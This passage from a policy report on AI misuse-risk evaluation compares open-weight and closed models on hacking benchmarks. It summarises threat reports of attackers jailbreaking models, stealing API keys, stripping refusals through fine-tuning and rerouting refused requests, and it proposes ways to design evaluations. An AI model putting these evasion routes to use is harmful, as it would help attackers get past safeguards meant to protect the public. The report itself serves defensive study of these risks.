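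Their framework has a related weakness. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. If open models always trail the frontier by the same distance, they will get the same level of checking even as they become much more dangerous. The framework's fixed "red lines" could prevent this, but only if developers test against them as carefully as they compare models with each other.

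Comparisons with closed models can also understate how useful an open model is to an attacker. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. But a provider can block a jailbreak or ban the user, so an open model that scores slightly below o3 may be more useful to an attacker who needs months of uninterrupted help.

### How far open models trail closed ones

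Since gpt-oss, the best open models have become much more capable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

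The lag depended on the type of task. On 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically trained beginner to those needing ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

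Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1 million, the bottom of the range OpenAI assumed for its attacker, someone could pay for more than 20,000 attempts with GLM-5.2.

Later measurements give similar lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In general ability, the gap may be smaller for the best open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

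Open models can become much more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap in hacking ability between the two groups has "broadly held" since July. But closed models made some of their largest advances in the spring, and open models have now reached that level. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

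Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June to a limited group of vetted organisations. About five months later, in November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on these tests. The identity checks and restrictions on Mythos 5 gave defenders time to prepare, but they could keep that level of skill from attackers only until open developers caught up.

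### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, illustrates what such tests can and can't show. The company made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, on 23 July.

The institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The average was 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American closed models. These averages don't translate directly into a percentage of the work, because later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes.

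Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. An average does not show Kimi K3's single success, which may be all an attacker needs. If its true success rate is one in ten, seven attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But the rate is uncertain after only ten attempts, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the first failure.

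The difference was larger in turning known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on a harder set of tasks.

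### Altered or unaltered models

Neither the joint test nor UK AISI's July comparison represented the strongest user of open weights. The joint test used Kimi K3 as a hosted model, before its weights were public, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests the testers could run. In the July comparison, UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and it thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do as a result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only with jailbreak prompts, while warning that people who run the model themselves can get round those safeguards anyway.

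The testers had turned off the safeguards around the closed models in the joint test to measure the models' full ability, so these were not the versions the public uses either. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test therefore compared an open model in a form anyone could use with versions of closed models that very few people can access.

For a user without special access, the difference in useful help may be much smaller than 17 steps versus 28.5 suggests, or may even favour the open model. For example, Anthropic's classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade them. For a team that can fine-tune, the open model's score is a minimum. OpenAI tried to estimate how much such a team could add to gpt-oss, but the gap in months does not measure this for Kimi K3.

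### Has another developer published such a test?

When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. No such study seems to have appeared since for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

Z.AI did more than most developers when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later published the open-weight framework with Z.AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Under the framework, developers should also treat tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. Anthropic's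 researchers later removed GLM-5.3's refusals, but that was only the first part of what OpenAI did.

Developers that don't publish such tests probably have the skill to run them, since any company that can train a frontier model can also fine-tune it. The cost may discourage some of them, and a bad result would create pressure not to release the model. Since nobody requires the test, a developer can skip it and avoid having to explain a bad result.

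Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will miss dangerous abilities or add safeguards that only look good in an evaluation. But a single standard test would be hard to design. The result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the data, the training method and many technical settings, and people can also alter models in other ways, such as merging two of them. Trying every combination would be impractical, and a model that resists one attack may still fail against another that the developer did not try.

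### Attackers with later tools

A test at release can't fully cover people who will use the weights years later. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple software for using tools, and they note that more elaborate systems, in which several agents share the work, have improved results elsewhere. Their hacking data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Later attackers may also have stronger models to generate training examples with.

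The clearest warning comes from hacking, where OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss barely helped. A year later, the further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Axios reported that this training included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. That fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability was a fair reading of the gpt-oss results in 2025, but the GLM result shows that it was not a safe assumption about later models and teams. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's attempt was poor, because the two projects differed in the model, the data and probably the amount of training.

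OpenAI's approach allows for some progress by attackers. Its internal methods in 2025 were presumably better than what most outsiders could use, so the results may also represent less skilled teams who learned similar methods a year or two later. But the results can't represent people using methods that didn't exist yet.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again when training methods, tools or the way it is released change significantly. If the weights are already published, a bad result would come too late to withdraw the model, but it could still be used to warn defenders and to help decide about the next release.

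The longer attackers will want a model, the further ahead its testers need to look. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking in June 2026, but Kimi K3 had overtaken it by late July. Few attackers with enough hardware to run these models would now spend millions on making gpt-oss good at hacking.

But smaller models may stay useful for longer because many more people can run them. The gpt-oss-120b files take about 61 gigabytes, compared with at least 217 for a compressed GLM-5.3. OpenAI also published a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, but the fine-tuning study covered only the larger one.

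## Who has been caught misusing models, and through which kind of access?

Safety policies and simulated tests describe hypothetical attackers, who can be compared with the real users that AI companies have banned and described in threat reports. Most published cases involve hacking, fraud or propaganda. Anthropic believes its September 2026 report was the first from any company to describe possible misuse of its models for biological weapons.

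### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to catalogue what the user had done, and gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they seem, any intelligence about them and how they avoid detection.
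- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model can contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is. The API and coding tools get the most points because they can automate actions.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. Better models may also explain some of it, because the same person making the same requests could get a higher risk score when using a more capable model.

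Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation). Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how much uplift they get, but the data can't establish this because nobody measured what these people could do without Claude. Claude also graded their skill from their prompts and use of tools, and may have credited some users with work the model did. And if Anthropic tends to notice people who are either very skilled or openly malicious, skill and harm could look unrelated among banned accounts even if they are correlated among attackers in general.

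The tasks people used the model for were a better guide. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had broken into, and these scored about 10 points higher on average than the rest. Most users wanted help earlier in an attack, and 560 used Claude to develop malware.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes and runs software for the user. This doesn't show that coding tools attract more misuse, because Guru and colleagues don't compare the figure with the share of all customers who use Claude Code. Accounts with long coding sessions were probably also more likely to be included, because those sessions leave more of the detail that inclusion required.

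People who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This is surprising because the formula adds points for using the API or coding tools. Either app users scored higher on other parts of the formula, or the difference was too small to detect among the roughly 170 accounts that hadn't misused Claude Code. The finding is a reason not to treat app users as harmless, but it doesn't show that the app and the API help an attacker equally.

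### Hackers who are hard to tell apart

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. The table compares five of its cases.

| Who was behind it | Access | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen API keys | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |
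| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | Their own accounts, then keys stolen from victims | More than a terabyte taken from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| A Russian-speaking espionage operator, probably working for the state | Claude Code | More than 20 organisations targeted, and email taken from at least eight |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Claude accounts | About 50 organisations targeted, and new flaws found in a major security product |
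| An Iranian operator spying on people in Iran | Free accounts on the Claude app | Malware and fake login pages, with no live attacks run through Claude |

The hacktivist, the criminals and the Russian operator all used AI agents to do much of the work in campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Townsend (2026) reports that Google holds a similar view, in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

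These cases are good evidence that one person can now run a large campaign, but much weaker evidence that an unskilled person can. The hacktivist had built a custom tool for finding exposed keys and may already have been a strong programmer. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They are closer to the "talented undergraduate" in Magic's policy than to a novice.

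The hacktivist spent a month using other people's API keys, so someone in Zhang's lowest money tier could have used far more computing than $1,000 would buy. A test that gives a poor attacker only a small budget may therefore underestimate what they can do.

Attackers can also get the software around the model from someone else. Anthropic found several operations using publicly available frameworks that coordinate AI agents to automate attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to multi-agent systems. A year earlier, the group had found that a maturing underground market in AI tools was lowering the barrier for less sophisticated criminals. A hacking test that represents novices only as people typing questions into a chatbot would miss those who use these tools.

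### Engineers and scientists

Most of the people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had expertise. A cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude Code in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. Its members had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Safeguards had blocked many of their requests, but not all.

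The five biology cases all involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. Their research could have served medicine or weapons. All of them had got round the company's ban on use from certain countries, but they used the models in different ways:

- One platform served dozens of life-science researchers, and its developer changed it to send requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.
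- A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help.
- A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour.
- Two researchers worked on toxins, and the biology classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, while these were specialists studying new compounds.

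The toxin cases show the risk of building safeguards for only one population. The classifier could have passed every test against novices and still let these requests through. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer such abilities is to restrict them to vetted users. But vetting works poorly against insiders, and some of these scientists belonged to state-supported programmes.

None of the five was a novice, but Anthropic found them by searching 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, and a search like that will mainly find scientists. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases therefore don't show that companies are wrong to worry about novices. They do support testing trained people as well, since many company thresholds don't cover people who are neither novices nor leading specialists.

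### Operations that use several models

OpenAI's reports give more evidence about people using ordinary ChatGPT accounts. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned Russian users who had hidden their location while promoting a think tank tied to an influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America behind a fake research organisation. The campaign already had staff and a plan, and ChatGPT was one of its tools. Its local employees wrote much of the published material themselves, and apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

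It seems to be common for attackers to use multiple models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found attackers adding AI to their existing workflows and increasingly using more than one model. The 2026 report of the same name notes that an operation may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of what is going on, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

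Anthropic's report describes a network of fake dating apps. Claude wrote messages for more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them in two weeks. Models from other providers produced the pictures and suggested replies for paid human workers. No single conversation revealed the fraud to Anthropic. A test of one model on one request would miss most of what made this operation work.

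Users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. Anthropic also found a reseller selling "Claude" access that led to a different model. According to Security Affairs' *Google*, a criminal service called Xanthorox claimed to be a private, custom-built AI but actually ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. What attackers say about which models they used is therefore poor evidence of how they got access.

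### Plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism starts with acts of violence rather than with a company's users, as threat reports do. Its tracker has more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

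These figures show that violent people use AI to prepare attacks, but not that AI caused the deaths, because some or all of the attackers might have succeeded without it. The attackers used at least 11 tools across a few dozen cases, so they evidently don't all depend on one unusually permissive model, though one popular chatbot could account for most cases. The totals don't separate consumer apps from APIs or open-weight models, so we can't tell from them which kind of access matters most.

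Public cases also take time to appear. Police have to identify a suspect, find out that the suspect used AI and disclose it, often in court. A count made in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the misuse of models released that spring. It also over-represents people whose chats the police could obtain, from a phone or from the company that ran the model.

### Who is missing from these records

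Providers are more likely to catch careless people. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed parts of their own infrastructure. OpenAI (2025) linked ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the users had posted evidence of their activities to a Telegram channel. Anthropic notes that people who openly state malicious intent are often less sophisticated, since more capable ones can make their requests look harmless.

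This can greatly distort the picture of who misuses models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 malicious users, of whom 200 are careful. If it catches half of the careless users and one in 20 of the careful ones, it will ban 410 people, only 10 of them careful. Careful users would make up 20% of the malicious users but about 2% of those banned.

Choosing which cases to publish has the opposite effect. Anthropic says its case studies cover the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Readers of threat reports therefore see the most impressive of the attackers who were careless or unlucky enough to be caught. Neither the bans nor the case studies show what share of all attackers are novices or experts.

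Counting accounts doesn't solve this, because an account doesn't always correspond to one user. The Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 separate organisations on Anthropic's system, and the reseller served more than a dozen customers through a single account. Some services also keep no record of what their users write, so an investigator may know that an account is suspicious but be unable to read its requests.

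Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report draws on Mandiant's investigations of computer break-ins as well as evidence from Gemini, Google's own model. Those investigations begin with a victim, so they can find attackers who never used Gemini. But an investigator who recovers malware often can't tell which model helped write it, or whether any did.

### What the cases show about each access mode

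For consumer apps, the cases show that free accounts and country restrictions don't keep out determined people. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian operator's openly malicious requests but was less reliable when the purpose was harder to see, so a safeguard test that uses only openly malicious requests could mislead. The cases can't show how many novices asked for help, met a refusal and gave up, because threat reports rarely include such people. Evaluators would need that number to judge how well an app's safeguards work against novices.

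In the API cases, the account holder and the attacker were often different people. A provider that assumes its API users are programmers with their own budgets will overlook resellers' customers, who may have no technical skill, and thieves, who aren't spending their own money. Nobody has published misuse rates for API and app users, so these cases don't show that API users are more dangerous.

Other users try to copy hosted models. Anthropic reports that before Z.AI released GLM-5.3, its staff tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and moved to models they considered less protected, including one from another American company. If Anthropic's account of its competitor is right, some of what one API customer extracts can later reach everyone who downloads that customer's open-weight model.

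In its September report, Anthropic reported only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, which involved distillation. That is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about two months of the period, and some people had moved to less protected models. The safeguards may have made misuse of Fable less attractive without reducing total misuse.

The records show almost nothing about misuse of open weights, because people who run a model on their own computer send no requests to a provider. Police might find the model and saved conversations if they seize the computer, but they first need another reason to suspect its owner. Threat reports sometimes give a partial view. For example, a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also ran a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of the second model only because the researcher had connected the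 software to it while still using Claude.

The small number of known cases involving open weights could mean that attackers avoid them, or that many attackers use them and nobody notices. Attackers may prefer hosted models because these are more capable and need no hardware. Security Affairs reports that most criminals rely on established services because they can't build their own models, but downloading a model takes far less skill than building one.

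## Should evaluations differ by access mode, and how would one be designed?

Records of real misuse mostly cover people who used hosted models carelessly, so they aren't enough to determine which attackers a developer should test for. One view is that each test should fit the people likely to use that release. Another is that developers should always test for the strongest attacker. A compromise is to run one capability test on the model, then adjust the safeguard test and the capability threshold at which the company must act for each access mode. The choice matters most when a company offers the same model in several ways, or sells access first and publishes the weights later.

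### Fitting the test to the likely users

The result of a test that fits the users describes something that could happen. A person typing into an app can't fine-tune the model, so a fine-tuned version's score is a poor guide to what that person could get. Restricting the app because of that score would take a useful product away from many people and make them little safer. Biologists who can judge an attack plan are also scarce, so developers should probably not use these experts' time on attackers who can't reach the model.

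OpenAI's policy comes closest to this view. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model, with the testers' efforts "tailored depending on the level of expected access". For example, testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI is going to release the weights. For every kind of release, though, OpenAI wants them to use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available software around the model.

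The main objection to fitting a test to the likely users is that they can change quickly. GLM-5.3's first users were a few selected security companies, and a test fitted to them would have been out of date within about two weeks. Thieves use other people's API keys, resellers bring in customers the provider never sees, and one published jailbreak can give novices what only experts could get before. A company also has an incentive to define its likely users narrowly, because that makes the test easier to pass.

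OpenAI's policy deals with part of this problem. It requires a new review when a change such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features" makes the old one inapplicable. That covers changes the company makes itself. If other people weaken the safeguards, for instance by posting a jailbreak, OpenAI promises to review the safeguards once it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working. By then some people may already have used the jailbreak.

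### Testing for the strongest attacker

A test for the strongest attacker is meant to give an upper limit on misuse risk. If a very capable team can't get dangerous help from a model, the model's safety doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret or stopping jailbreaks. Companies also couldn't make the test easier by choosing a weak attacker. Tse and colleagues support this approach for open weights. They want developers to judge the worst case, which is what a well-resourced team could extract through fine-tuning.

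But the attacker who gains most from a model may not be the most expert one. A model might help a biology student a lot and leading virologists not at all, so a trial with only virologists could find no uplift and miss the danger from the student. To find an upper limit on uplift, testers would have to combine the most skilled elicitation with participants who lack the knowledge the model supplies.

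This approach can also raise too many alarms. A capable model will probably give some help to a team with enough money and time, so the test might produce the same warning about every frontier model. It then wouldn't help a company choose between releasing a model in an app and releasing it as a download. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that very conservative safeguard tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

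A company that hosts a model can also estimate the chance that someone will steal the weights and include that risk in its assessment, instead of treating theft as certain. Published weights require no such estimate, because anyone can download them. The case for testing against the strongest attacker is therefore much better for open weights than for an app.

### One capability test, several safeguard tests

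The compromise is appealing for cases like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because they share one underlying model, one capability test can cover both, and only the safeguard tests have to differ.

A single capability test still has to assume some level of elicitation. A test that uses only prompts would understate what API customers and teams with the weights can do, while a test of a fine-tuned model would overstate what app users can get.

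A developer can avoid this problem by running the same tasks at several levels of elicitation (prompts only, then tools and agents, then fine-tuning) and reporting every score. For each release, it would use the score at the highest level that users can reach, either by themselves or through other people's work. A company that never intends to publish a model's weights could skip the fine-tuning, but should then state that its results don't cover theft of the weights. The extra work would mainly burden small developers, who rarely train frontier models.

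Results from uplift trials are harder to reuse across access modes, because the trials measure people as well as the model. A trial in which novices type questions into a chatbot can't stand for novices who use a ready-made agent through an API. Developers also have no agreed way to decide how far to move the threshold when they publish a model's weights.

### The rules that already exist

OpenAI keeps the same capability thresholds for every access mode but varies the elicitation and safeguards. It can justify a release by arguing that malicious users won't get round the safeguards, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access. None of these arguments works well for weights that anyone can download and fine-tune, so OpenAI would find it very hard to justify publishing the weights of a model above its "High" threshold, although its policy doesn't forbid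 it.

The policy has one exception, which applies when another developer releases a model above a threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements if it first judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The exception means that OpenAI's thresholds and safeguards use different baselines. Its novice threshold for biology measures help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided, so a competitor's release doesn't affect whether a model has crossed it, though the release can affect which safeguards OpenAI has to apply to the model.

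Tse and colleagues go further, arguing that the threshold itself should be lower for open weights. A company can judge a hosted model as it will run, with refusals and monitoring in place. Published weights reach more kinds of attacker in settings the developer can't control, so the same measured ability is more dangerous. They weigh these factors against how much harm society could withstand, and sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, so the developer can publish the weights. The yellow zone calls for a staged or restricted release, and the red zone calls for suspending the release.

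The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be or how to combine the factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer could also count the risk of fine-tuning twice, by fine-tuning the model in testing to find the worst case and then lowering the threshold because users could fine-tune it. The larger number of attackers and the lack of monitoring would still be reasons to lower the threshold. Tse and colleagues also suggest that thresholds for open models could rise over time if the community finds threats and builds defences, but they don't estimate how much this would help.

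The European Union leaves more of these choices to companies. The safety chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario, and to match the model's expected use, including its tools. Safeguard tests must account for adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks, and for how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Signing the code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

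The code lists several risk sources that depend on access, including the release strategy, how easily people can remove guardrails, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. But it doesn't define the misuse actors whom testers have to match, so a company can choose its own. The code is much more precise about outsiders who might try to steal a company's model weights, whom it describes as roughly ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

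The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported with the code's requirement. It lists measures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per task in some weapons tests. A company that reports a score from five attempts should also state whether its assumed attacker could tell which answer was right.

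Outside testers may be unable to match an attacker. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that these testers often get limited access, information and time. They add that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The code does suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but a tester with 20 days and only an API can't stand for a team that has the weights.

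NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US government's standards agency. It recommends that developers consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which testers succeed. This is more useful than a single pass or fail because it helps a company see which kinds of release would be dangerous.

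Testers often have less skill, time or money than the attacker. NIST suggests giving testers extra access, splitting a complex task into parts, or allowing for the gap when interpreting the result. Developers should also consider whether a planned release changes how many people can reach the model and how much access they get.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula can combine the number of attackers with their skill. For each tier of attackers, let *N* be the number of would-be attackers in a year, *e* the chance that a given attacker gets the model's help, and *u* the amount by which that help raises their chance of success. The risk for an access mode is the sum of *N × e × u* over all tiers, which is the expected number of extra successful attacks in a year.

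Every number in this example is invented. It has 1,000 novices, 50 skilled individuals and two expert teams.

| Input | Novices | Skilled individuals | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, would-be attackers | 1,000 | 50 | 2 |
| *u*, added chance of success | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| *e*, consumer app | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *e*, API | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *e*, open weights at release | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
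| *e*, open weights after an uncensored derivative appears | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At release, novices rarely get help from the open weights because few of them can run the model or get past its refusals. Once somebody offers an easy-to-use uncensored derivative, nearly all of them can. These results come from multiplying the inputs.

| Access mode | Novices | Skilled individuals | Expert teams | Sum | Novices' share |
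|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 24% |
| API | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.119 | 25% |
| Open weights at release | 0.020 | 0.175 | 0.019 | 0.214 | 9% |
| Open weights after an uncensored derivative appears | 0.900 | 0.238 | 0.019 | 1.157 | 78% |

The app would lead to about one extra successful attack every 12 years, while the open weights would lead to slightly more than one a year once a derivative exists. Skilled individuals account for most of the risk in the first three rows, but novices do in the last.

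A developer that considered only who could use the weights on release day would therefore design its test for the wrong people. Stripped copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within about six weeks. If the same happened here, the first year would have six weeks at the lower rate and 46 at the higher one. The total would be about 1.05, so the release-day figure of 0.214 would be a poor guide even to that year.

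In this example, "lower thresholds" for open weights would mean that the model's uplift has to be about 14 times smaller in every tier to keep the risk as low as the app's. The factor of 14 comes from invented numbers, but a developer could use the same method with its own estimates.

The calculation can also include theft. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the app's model and publishes it, and that an uncensored derivative follows at once. This adds about 0.02 to the app's risk of 0.082. Doubling the app's risk would take about an 8% annual chance of theft. With these numbers, a company with good security has little reason to treat its app as though the weights were already public.

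The strongest attackers matter little here because the formula counts every successful attack equally. If an expert team's attack did 100 times as much harm as anyone else's, expert teams would account for about 94% of the app's risk. The weighted totals would be 1.27 for the app and 3.04 for the open weights with a derivative, so the open weights would carry 2.4 times the app's risk instead of 14 times. People may want to test for the strongest attacker because they expect that attacker to do far more damage.

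### Which input is least known

Evaluators know most about *e*, since they can measure how long it takes to break a model's safeguards or strip them out, and how often novices succeed with a copied jailbreak. The 0.9 for novices is still uncertain, because some won't find a good copy or a host that runs it. If only 30% of them got help, the last sum would be about 0.56.

The number of would-be attackers, *N*, is probably the least known quantity, because threat reports cover only people who were caught. An error that multiplies every tier by the same factor doesn't change how the access modes compare, but it does affect whether any of them is acceptable. *N* may also depend on the release itself, since an easy-to-use uncensored model could tempt people who would otherwise not have tried.

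Novice uplift is the more important unknown when choosing between access modes. If *u* is zero for novices, the last sum falls from 1.157 to 0.257, and publishing the weights is about four times as risky as offering the app, rather than 14 times. The results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models were consistent with both no benefit and a large one.

A larger trial would be of limited help because the relevant chances are so small. Even if every participant with a model failed, researchers would need about 3,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.1%. The laboratory trial had 77 people with models, so even if all of them had failed, the upper limit would have been about 4%. Researchers therefore have to estimate *u* partly from progress on intermediate steps and partly from expert judgement.

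Multiplying averages can also miss a correlation between the inputs. The 2% of novices who get past an app's safeguards may be more able and persistent than the rest. If their *u* were 0.005 instead of 0.001, they would contribute 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the app's total would nearly double.

### Quantitative safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant, using a more detailed version of this formula. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the damage from a successful one and by the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long someone works on the attack, which varies from person to person. The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

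Their model replaces the fixed chance *e* with time. In an earlier example, a novice needed 30 days without safeguards and 70 with them. Suppose 60 out of 100 novices would keep going for 30 days, but only 15 for 70 days. The safeguards would then cut the number who keep going long enough by three quarters, even though every safeguard can be broken. This is more realistic than assuming that safeguards either stop a person or don't.

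However, the developer has to ask experts how many people would try and how long they would persist, and these are the model's least certain inputs. The model also assumes that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. The first assumption would fail if one attacker published a method that worked. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can choose cautious values. They consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none.

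The safety case covers only novices and depends on a separate claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above the limit by helping anyone else. In the invented example, novices account for 24% of the app's risk, so that claim would have to cover the other 76%. A developer could instead repeat the calculation for skilled individuals and expert teams, with separate estimates for each group, and add the results.

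Open weights are outside the paper's scope, but its equations show why they need a different argument. An easily obtained uncensored derivative removes the delay that safeguards cause, just as a shared universal jailbreak does. A safety case for open weights would have to show that even the uncensored model gives attackers too little help, that they can already get the same help elsewhere, or that society has become better at preventing the harm. Clymer and colleagues mention the last possibility, which in their model would lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does.

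One part of their method would be useful for a model with several kinds of access. The main testers keep their accounts even when they break the rules, but the developer adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. A company whose app and API differed only in those checks could repeat just the separate team's test.

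### Designing an evaluation

Suppose a company offers a new model through an app and an API, and may publish the weights in six months. It wants to know whether the model would help people make a known biological weapon.

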